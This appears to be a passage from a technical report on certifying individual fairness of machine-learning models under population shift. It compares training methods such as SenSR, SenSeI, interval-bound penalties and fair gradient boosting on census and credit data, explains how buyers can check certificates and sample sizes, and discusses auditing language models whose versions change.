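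Yurochkin and Sun used ρ = 5 for their two text tasks. In toxic-comment detection, SenSeI gave the most consistent predictions but lowered balanced accuracy from 80.7% to 79.1%, compared with 79.4% for SenSR. In occupation prediction, its balanced accuracy was 84.3%, against 84.2% for ordinary training, and the share of biographies that got the same prediction after their pronouns were swapped rose from 94.2% to 97.7%. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender kept the model from relying on misleading associations between gender and occupation.

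A simpler method, counterfactual logit pairing, did almost as well on these tasks. It penalizes the difference between the model's outputs for a comment and for a copy whose identity term has been replaced with another chosen at random. Its verdicts were the same across all 50 versions for 76.3% of comments, compared with 77.3% for SenSeI, and both figures have an uncertainty of more than four percentage points. A developer who can list the changes that should not affect the verdict may not need to search for the worst one. However, Yurochkin and Sun found it unclear how to write such a list for census records.

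On those records they raised ρ to 40. The network gave husbands and wives the same prediction slightly more often than SenSR did (94.5% against 93.4%), but it was less consistent across gender and race (96.3% against 98.4%) and had lower balanced accuracy (76.8% against 78.9%).

### Putting the bound into the loss

To get a good certificate, a developer can train the network to have one. The interval method uses only multiplication, addition, absolute values and ReLUs, so gradient steps can reduce its bounds in the same way as they reduce a loss. Wicker and colleagues propose three penalties, each of which training adds to the ordinary loss with a weight of ρ:

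- **F-IBP** builds the box of radius δ around each person in the batch and penalizes the average width of the resulting score ranges.
- **L-DIF** looks for moves within the budget γ that lead to large violations, then penalizes the average violation it finds among the moved people. This is the lower bound on the worst population.
- **U-DIF** shares out γ among the people as extra radii, in the way that makes the average width as large as it can, and penalizes the widths of the enlarged boxes. This is the intended upper bound.

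After computing the penalty, each method adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. With γ = 0, U-DIF becomes F-IBP. Wicker and colleagues introduced L-DIF because the upper bound may be uninformative at the start of training. When every range runs from almost 0 to almost 1, a small change in the weights barely affects its width, so the gradient is of little use for training.

The penalties differ in how strongly they discourage legitimate differences. In the example with slope s, the true violation is 0.05s, but the F-IBP penalty is 0.1s and the U-DIF penalty, with γ = 0.1 and p = 1, is 0.3s. Training with F-IBP therefore produces a constant model once ρ exceeds 4, and training with U-DIF does so once ρ exceeds 1.33.

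F-IBP never took more than five minutes to train networks with over 4,000 neurons on a laptop. L-DIF, the slowest of the three, took under an hour for 4,096 neurons. By contrast, training against a mixed-integer solver can take ten hours for 64 neurons, even on a machine with several graphics processors.

A developer could also penalize the dual formula, λγᵖ plus the average of Mᵢ(λ), and adjust λ during training as SenSeI does. That would avoid the unreliable search over radii, and the penalty would be a valid upper bound for the batch. This approach extends the published methods and still needs testing.

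### What certification cost on three census tasks

Wicker and colleagues compared five training methods on the Folktables data, using networks with two layers of 256 neurons. The bounds below are their upper bounds on the worst average violation for 1,000 test people, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The search over radii that produced these bounds has gaps in its proofs, so they are better for comparing methods than as certificates. The last row, from Ding and colleagues, gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

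| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Health coverage: accuracy | Health coverage: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected feature removed | 82.0% | 1.000 | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| F-IBP | 77.1% | 0.130 | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| L-DIF | 76.3% | 0.095 | 73.8% | 0.091 | 69.8% | 0.136 |
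| U-DIF | 72.5% | 0.042 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |
| Same answer for everyone | 63.1% | 0 | 56.7% | 0 | 70.2% | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from putting any interval bound into the loss. For income, F-IBP reduces accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with removing the protected feature, and lowers the bound from 1.000 to 0.130. Moving from L-DIF to U-DIF reduces accuracy by another 3.8 points and lowers the bound by only 0.053. For employment, SenSR and F-IBP are equally accurate, but F-IBP's bound is less than a third of SenSR's.

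L-DIF ended with lower bounds than F-IBP on every task, which is puzzling because its penalty, as defined, depends on violations found by search and does not directly narrow the interval bounds. SenSR also relies on a search, and its bounds stayed high. The L-DIF experiments may have penalized interval widths around the moved people rather than the violations found by search, and the released code should show which penalty they used.

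Each method could also trade accuracy for a smaller bound by changing ρ, but the comparison gives only one result per method and task, without error bars. The settings listed for the base networks are δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.025. If training used these values, the test conditions were harder than the training conditions, and training at the test radii might give a different trade-off.

### Are the strictest models still useful?

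A model that gives everyone the same score has a bound of zero, so a low bound could mean that training has removed most of the model's predictive power. For income, removing only the protected feature gives an accuracy 18.9 points above always predicting the more common outcome, and U-DIF keeps 9.4 of those points. For employment, it keeps 15.7 of 24.2. The U-DIF networks lose much of this advantage but are clearly not constant.

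For health coverage, all three certified networks do worse than the constant prediction, at 69.9%, 69.8% and 68.1% against 70.2%. The comparison is not exact, because Ding and colleagues used national data from 2018, while Wicker and colleagues used data from 2015 to 2021, in which the share of the more common outcome may have been different. Even the network without a fairness penalty beats the constant prediction by only 1.9 points. Ding and colleagues reached 78.5% on this task with boosted decision trees, so the network may have been a poor starting point. Either way, a lender should not accept a coverage model of this kind on the basis of its bound. Researchers still use the same tasks to test fair training, for example in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), and future comparisons would be easier to interpret if they included the constant prediction.

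Training can also lower the bound without affecting accuracy, by moving all scores closer to the cut-off. In the example with slope s, a slope of 0.1 gives scores of 0.54 to the applicants who repay and 0.46 to those who default. With a cut-off of 0.5, every decision is still right, but the violation has fallen from 0.05 to 0.005. Shrinking all scores towards the cut-off by a factor of ten divides every violation by ten but changes no decisions, so two similar applicants on either side of the cut-off still get opposite answers.

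A fairness penalty encourages compressed scores, although the ordinary loss usually rewards confident correct ones. U-DIF's average local bound for employment rounded to 0.000, even though the network was 72.4% accurate. Compressed scores are one possible explanation. A developer can check by reporting the spread of the scores or counting how often similar people get different decisions.

### Decision trees

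Lenders often use gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither SenSR nor SenSeI can search with it. Vargo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, solve this by letting people move only to the features of someone else in the training data. After an ordinary first tree, their algorithm, BuDRO, repeats these steps:

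1. For every pair of people, compute the loss if one kept their own outcome but had the other's features.
2. Choose λ by the same rule as SenSR, then move each person to the features with the largest loss minus λ times the squared fair distance.
3. Weight each combination of features and outcome by the number of people who moved there.
4. Fit the next tree to the weighted data.

No step needs a gradient with respect to people's features. Comparing all pairs takes n² calculations, but the developer can save time by comparing each person only with close neighbours, found once in advance.

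However, the search cannot find unfair treatment in places where the training data contain nobody. The error from this restriction shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and more slowly when the search has to cover more dimensions. With two dimensions, halving the error takes 16 times as many people, and with five it takes 1,024 times as many. Vargo and colleagues point out that a fair metric can keep the number of dimensions small, because comparable people may differ in only a few ways.

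They tested the method on three datasets. On 1,000 German credit records, with age as the protected attribute, balanced accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 71.5%. The share of people whose prediction did not depend on a feature recording sex and marital status rose from 92.0% to 97.4%. On Adult, a 1994 census dataset, consistency across gender and race rose from 91.3% to 95.7%, while balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.5%, still above SenSR's 78.9%. Consistency between husbands and wives hardly changed, because ordinary boosted trees already scored 94.2%. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, predictions became completely consistent across gender and race, and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.2%.

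Vargo and colleagues say the gap between the worst loss and the ordinary loss can be used to certify the finished model. Their search covers only part of the Wasserstein ball, so for a given sample it gives a lower bound on the worst loss, and they prove only that the error goes to zero as the sample grows. The lender can get a proven bound on the local violation from the trees. The lender finds the highest and lowest values each tree can give within the box around an applicant, then adds up the highs and the lows separately across trees. The applicant's score and those of all similar people lie between the two totals. Like the interval method's bound, this one can be loose because the highest values in different trees may belong to different people.

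### Linear models

Ding and colleagues also tested logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid. Its accuracy was 77.1% for income and 74.3% for employment, the same as that of the F-IBP networks. The samples differ, so the exact match is a coincidence, but such similar accuracies suggest that certified networks may have lost most of their advantage over much simpler models, which are far easier to certify.

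For a weighted sum with weights w, the largest possible difference between two similar people's scores is δ × √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w). A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a logistic regression's violation is at most a quarter of this number for every possible applicant, and therefore for every population, whatever the value of γ. To certify ε = 0.05 at δ = 0.05, the square root has to be at most 4. Under the loan metric, a weight of 3 on income and 0.26 on the index meets that limit. The developer can impose the limit as a simple constraint during training, without search or interval bounds.

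When the score and the causal model are both linear, a formula from Ehyaei and colleagues offers a similar shortcut for the loss guarantee. Training can directly minimize the loss among the worst twins plus a penalty. Suppose the score is 0.6 × income + 0.1 × index, the index is sensitive, and neither feature affects the other. With p = 1, γ = 0.1 and a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of score, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

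That number covers only the weight on income, because the weight on the index affects the loss through each person's worst twin. An applicant who repaid and has 0.5 on both features scores 0.35, for an absolute error of 0.65. The twin with an index of 0 scores 0.30, which raises the error to 0.70. If everyone were like this applicant, the worst average loss would be 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76, reached when everyone's index falls to 0 and income score falls by 0.1.

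For squared errors and p = 2, we add the penalty to the square root of the average squared error among the worst twins, then square the sum. If that average is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.06, the worst average is (0.5 + 0.06)² ≈ 0.314.

If the sensitive attribute has no upper or lower limit, the worst loss is finite only when the attribute's total effect on the score, including its effect through other features, is zero. In the earlier causal model where gender raises education and income, a score with weights of 0.1 on each of those two needs a weight of −0.4 on gender to cancel the total effect. A developer who cannot use gender as an input would need a weight on education of −3 times the weight on income, which makes little sense for a loan. Gender takes only two values in the data, so the developer can instead accept some dependence on it and use the worst-twin term to discourage that dependence.

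For nonlinear models, when p is at least 2, Ehyaei and colleagues replace the fixed weight with an average of how steeply each person's loss changes. This approximation has an error of order γ², so it can guide training but cannot serve as a certificate.

They tested their method on Adult, COMPAS, and simulated data. After fitting a linear causal model to each real dataset, they trained logistic regressions with 100 random seeds and measured the share of people whose decision differed from that of someone within a distance of 0.05 or 0.01. In every case, their method gave a lower share than ordinary training, adversarial training without a causal model, and a method designed to help rejected people obtain a better decision. It was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

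This measure counts decisions, so compressing the scores would not improve it. However, it uses the same causal distance as the training method, so it would not reveal a mistake in the fitted causal model. The husband-and-wife test that Vargo and colleagues used could reveal a mistake in their metric, because the labels "husband" and "wife" correlate with gender but are not themselves protected.

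## Judging a finished certificate

A lender that buys a model may receive a fairness certificate from the seller. The certified bound means little without the settings used to compute it, because changing some of them can lower the bound without making the model fairer.

### What the certificate must include

The table shows the entries for an invented model that scores applicants on their income score and neighbourhood index.

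| Entry | Example | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights and of the code that prepares the data | A retrained model needs a new certificate |
| Fair metric | Weight 1 on income, 0.01 on the index | Determines who counts as similar |
| Similarity radius δ | 0.05 | A smaller δ lowers the bound |
| Feature scaling | An income score of 1 means $200,000 | Turns δ and γ into real differences |
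| Transport cost | Ordinary distance between features | Determines which populations are near |
| Order p | 1 | Determines whether a few people may change a lot |
| Shift radius γ | 0.1 | A smaller γ lowers the bound |
| Sample | 1,000 Californian applicants from 2025, none of them in the training data | The ball is centred on these people |
| Upper bound | 0.13, plus 0.039 for sampling error at 95% confidence | No covered population should be worse |
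| Lower bound | 0.06, with the people who produce it | At least one covered population is this bad |

A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. With this scaling, two applicants with the same index count as similar if their incomes differ by at most $10,000.

The lower bound is easy to check. The seller lists where the search moved each of the 1,000 applicants, along with the similar person whose score differs most. The buyer confirms that the moves average at most 0.1 and that each pair lies within fair distance 0.05, then runs the model on all 2,000 people and averages the score differences between the pairs' members.

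The upper bound needs more care because the published search for it can stop at too low a value. If the seller used the dual formula and includes the multiplier λ, the buyer can recompute the bound without searching over λ again, since every λ gives a valid bound. The buyer needs access to the weights to do this.

### Reading the gap between the bounds

If both bounds are valid, the worst average for populations within γ of the sample lies between 0.06 and 0.13. A regulator who requires at most 0.2 can approve the model, even after adding 0.039 for sampling error. One who requires at most 0.05 can reject it, because the search has found a population that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.1, the regulator can't decide until the seller tightens one of the bounds.

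Where the limit falls relative to the bounds matters more than the ratio between them. An upper bound of 0.01 is ten times a lower bound of 0.001, but few regulators would care. With bounds of 0.5 and 0.05, the same ratio makes the certificate nearly useless. Wicker and colleagues found an almost tenfold ratio for a small network at γ = 0.2, but that ratio alone doesn't show whether their certificate was useful.

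In tests, the upper bounds became looser as the networks grew. A buyer who compares two models by their upper bounds alone may therefore choose the smaller network even if the larger one is equally fair. Comparing the lower bounds as well helps, although the search that produces them may also miss more unfair cases in a larger network.

To find out where a gap comes from, the buyer can ask for the upper bound at γ = 0, which allows no population shift. Wicker and colleagues trained one employment network with F-IBP, which penalizes interval widths around sampled people. Its bound was 0.040 at γ = 0 and 0.178 at γ = 0.1, so most of the latter bound came from the allowance for shift. Their ordinary employment network already had a bound of 0.891 at γ = 0, so either the network was really unfair or the verifier was loose.

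A slower verifier can often determine which. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a toolkit for checking neural networks, reports fairness checks on the 1994 census data that took 0.72 to 0.78 seconds per person, or about 13 minutes per 1,000 people, when only the sensitive attribute varied. In these checks, the toolkit verified fair treatment for 87% to 89% of people. This share fell as other features were allowed to vary more, which is the relevant case when the similarity radius is above zero.

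### Do the bounds match real shifts?

Wicker and colleagues compared their bounds with real populations. For the F-IBP networks, the table shows the earlier figures for the original population and the worst real shift, alongside the upper bound for γ = 0.1.

| Task | Original population | Worst real shift | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| Employment | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.178 |
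| Health coverage | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.288 |

The upper bound exceeds the worst real shift by 14% for health coverage, 41% for income and 98% for employment. Certificates for neural networks are often much looser.

A second test applied models trained on Californian data to other states and across years. The lower bound closely followed the figure for the worst real state.

However, the "observed" violations in both tests are themselves interval bounds, not differences found between pairs of similar people.

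In the earlier example, where the model's score equals the income score, the true violation is 0.05 everywhere and the certificate is 0.3. The "observed" violation would be 0.1 in every state, so a reader would conclude that the certificate is three times the true violation, when it is six times.

If the calculation is correct, the upper bound also has to exceed the observed figure in any state within γ of the sample. The wide box around a sampled applicant contains the small box around any person that applicant could become, so its range of scores is at least as wide. Comparing the two numbers can therefore reveal a programming error or a γ that was too small, but not how close either number is to the true violation.

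The result for the lower bound is more useful. A state's true violation cannot exceed its interval bound, and the search found hypothetical populations with violations about as large as the highest of these bounds. So none of the real states can have been much worse than the worst population the search found. For models like these, the lower bound may predict the worst real state better than the upper bound does, although it is not a guarantee.

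A fairer test would run the search separately in each state. If it found an average violation of 0.05 in a state with an interval bound of 0.09, the true average violation would lie between the two, and the buyer could see how much of the observed figure came from looseness in the bound.

### How many people are enough

The sample is only part of the population it came from. Wicker and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to decide how large it has to be:

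people needed = ln(2 / risk) / (2 × margin²),

where the risk is the chance that the error exceeds the margin. For 95% confidence the risk is 0.05 and ln(2/0.05) is 3.69. That gives the earlier figure of about 740 people for a margin of 0.05, and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. A margin one fifth as large always takes 25 times as many people.

This formula covers errors in both directions. A buyer usually worries only that the bound is too low, and covering only that error changes the 2 inside the logarithm to a 1 and reduces the two numbers to about 600 and 15,000.

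The margin matters most for models with the lowest bounds. With 1,000 people and a λ chosen in advance, the margin is 0.039. The lowest bound Wicker and colleagues reported for the income task was 0.042, so adding the margin would nearly double it. To certify an average violation of at most 0.05, a seller needs about 600 people even for a perfectly fair model. If the bound is 0.042, the margin can be at most 0.008, which requires about 23,400 people.

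### Why the training data are not enough

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that the developer fixed before looking at the sample. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, each of which treats a different 10% of people unfairly. On a sample of 100 people, the best-looking candidate will usually appear to treat two or fewer unfairly, by luck. If the developer picks that candidate and certifies it on the same 100 people, the certificate will usually show an unfairness rate of 2% or less when the true rate is 10%.

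A developer who picks a model from a finite list of candidates can widen the margin to account for that choice. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 people, the margin rises from 0.039 to 0.070. But a network's weights can take infinitely many values, so a certificate based on the training data needs a uniform convergence result, which limits the sampling error for every possible model at once.

Yurochkin and Sun prove one for the counterpart guarantee, which SenSeI trains for. With probability at least 1 − t, the worst average difference in the sample is within

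48 × (J + DS/δ) / √n + S × √(ln(2/t) / 2n)

of the worst average difference in the population. Here D is the largest fair distance between any two people, S is the largest possible difference in output, and J measures how much the possible models differ from each other.

Yurochkin and colleagues have a similar result for the loss guarantee, which SenSR trains for. Their limit on the error is

48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nγ) + Lκ/√γ + M × √(ln(2/t) / 2n),

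where C plays the same role as J, L is the most the loss can change per unit of fair distance, and M is the largest possible loss. The third term is the cost of an error κ in the fair metric, described earlier. For the gap between the worst loss and the ordinary loss, the limit is twice as large.

Yurochkin and Sun conclude that a practitioner can certify a model by checking its worst average on its training data. That is true for a very large sample, but the constants make it impractical for an ordinary one. Suppose J and C are 0 and D, S and L are 1. With δ = 0.05 in the first formula and γ = 0.0025 in the second, both formulas contain a term equal to 960/√n. For 1,000 people this term is about 30, although no violation can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 370 million people.

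Another problem with the second formula is that it assumes L is finite. If the metric ignores a sensitive direction completely, two people at distance zero can have different losses, which makes L infinite. L is then finite only if no possible model uses the sensitive direction, in which case SenSR would have nothing to correct.

Le and Malick (2024) avoid the added margin in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. They show that if the radius of the ball exceeds a constant divided by √n, and the sample is large enough, the worst average in the ball is very likely to be at least as high as the true average in the population. This holds for every model at once. The required radius shrinks at the same rate however many features there are, unlike the radius needed to contain the whole population.

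The constant can still be large, because it also contains a factor of 48. If the radius is too large, the worst average loss for some possible model reaches the highest value that loss can take anywhere, and the guarantee for that model is empty. The theorem also covers only the population the sample came from. If a lender needs all of γ to cover sampling error, none of it remains to cover changes in next year's applicants.

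For most buyers, the simplest choice is a sample that the developer never used, because the margin then does not depend on the size of the network. But a developer who fails, retrains and tries again on the same people gradually turns the sample into training data. After 20 attempts on 1,000 people, the margin should be about 0.055 instead of 0.039. The seller should therefore report the number of models tried on the sample.

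### Similar people and unequal groups

Even an accurate certificate of individual fairness does not limit the gap between groups. Wicker and colleagues also measured group fairness in their networks and found that training for individual fairness could make group disparities larger or smaller.

Suppose a model's score is 0.6 × income + 0.4 × index. Under the loan metric, its violation at δ = 0.05 is about 0.20. Training removes the weight on the index and leaves the weight on income, which lowers the violation to 0.03. The effect on groups depends on where people live:

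- Group A has an average income score of 0.6 and an average index of 0.8, and group B has 0.4 and 0.3. The gap in average scores falls from 0.32 to 0.12.
- Incomes are the same, but group B lives in expensive city postcodes and has an average index of 0.9, while group A has 0.5. The gap was 0.04 in favour of group B and becomes 0.12 in favour of group A.

In the second case, the index had been offsetting a difference in income. The new model follows the fair metric more closely, but someone still has to decide whether the larger gap is acceptable.

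A buyer who cares about gaps between groups in shifted populations needs a different audit. *From Fragile to Certified* describes one that bounds how far two groups' rates, such as approval rates, can differ in any population within γ of the sample. It needs no fair metric because it doesn't compare similar individuals, so a lender could pass it while giving similar people opposite answers, as long as that happened equally often in both groups.

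The audit finds the people whose decisions are easiest to change. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants belong to a majority and 20 to a minority. Changing one majority decision changes the gap in approval rates by 1/80, or 0.0125, while changing one minority decision changes it by 1/20, or 0.05. With p = 1 and γ = 0.01, the applicants can move a total distance of 1. If everyone is 0.2 from the cut-off, that is enough to change five decisions. Changing five minority decisions changes the gap by 0.25, four times as much as changing five majority decisions.

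Small minorities therefore make a group certificate hard to obtain. When p is infinite, the worst gap is at most

current gap + (share of people within γ of the cut-off) / (smaller group's share of the population).

If 1% of people are that close to the cut-off, the second term is 0.02 for two equal groups and 0.2 for a minority of 5%.

In the experiment that trained 10,000 classifiers on different draws of credit data, the researchers also computed the worst-case gap for γ = 0.01 and p = 2. It was usually larger than the true gap in the full data, as it should be. But the paper presents the theorem behind the audit as covering shifted populations, when the theorem's inequality covers only the population the sample came from.

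The calculated worst gap can also be too low for a neural network. The calculation requires each person's distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, but the search for that point may find one further away. The audit would then overestimate the movement needed to change a decision, and so underestimate the gap.

### When the model changes

A certificate covers one fixed set of weights. A lender that runs its own copy of a model can check that the hash of its weights matches the one in the certificate, but a lender that sends applications to a provider's language model usually sees only the model's name, so it can't make this check.

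*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how far a model's name can be relied on. The study asked language models from five providers whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. It made 248,400 calls in three waves over 13 months. Only one of the four models from the first wave, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later.

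Facchini sent that model the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, making 5,400 calls each time. The pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together), and the average extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A third wave five weeks later showed no detectable change from the second, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation.

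The evidence for any particular effect is weaker, because none of the nine changes remained significant once Facchini allowed for differences between founders' names and corrected for multiple tests. The study also cannot show whether OpenAI replaced the weights or changed something else, such as a safety filter or the hardware. This distinction hardly matters to a lender, because either kind of change can alter scores.

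The main bias stayed in the same direction. All 16 runs with the original pitch favoured elite universities, whichever model Facchini used. An old audit can therefore still suggest what kind of bias to look for, but a certificate is a claim about the size of the bias, which changed.

Providers offer little protection against this. Facchini reviewed the documents of the five providers and one hosting company, and found stated notice periods of none to six months. In the two cases where policy could be compared with practice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. No contract guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to its successor, and announced this in a changelog, not in the model's responses. Facchini recommends recording the model version in every response and doing a new audit whenever the model changes.

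A version record still depends on trust in the provider. Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce that dependence by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In *FairProof* (2024), the provider publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. For each applicant, it then proves a radius within which the model treats everyone alike. *FairZK* (2025) reports generating a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

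A proof about the committed model is of little use if the provider uses a different model to answer customers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a protocol that checks that the committed model answers the vast majority of customers' queries. The protocol certifies group fairness, not similar treatment under a population shift. But the interval method uses only simple arithmetic and comparisons, so a provider could in principle prove a shift certificate the same way.
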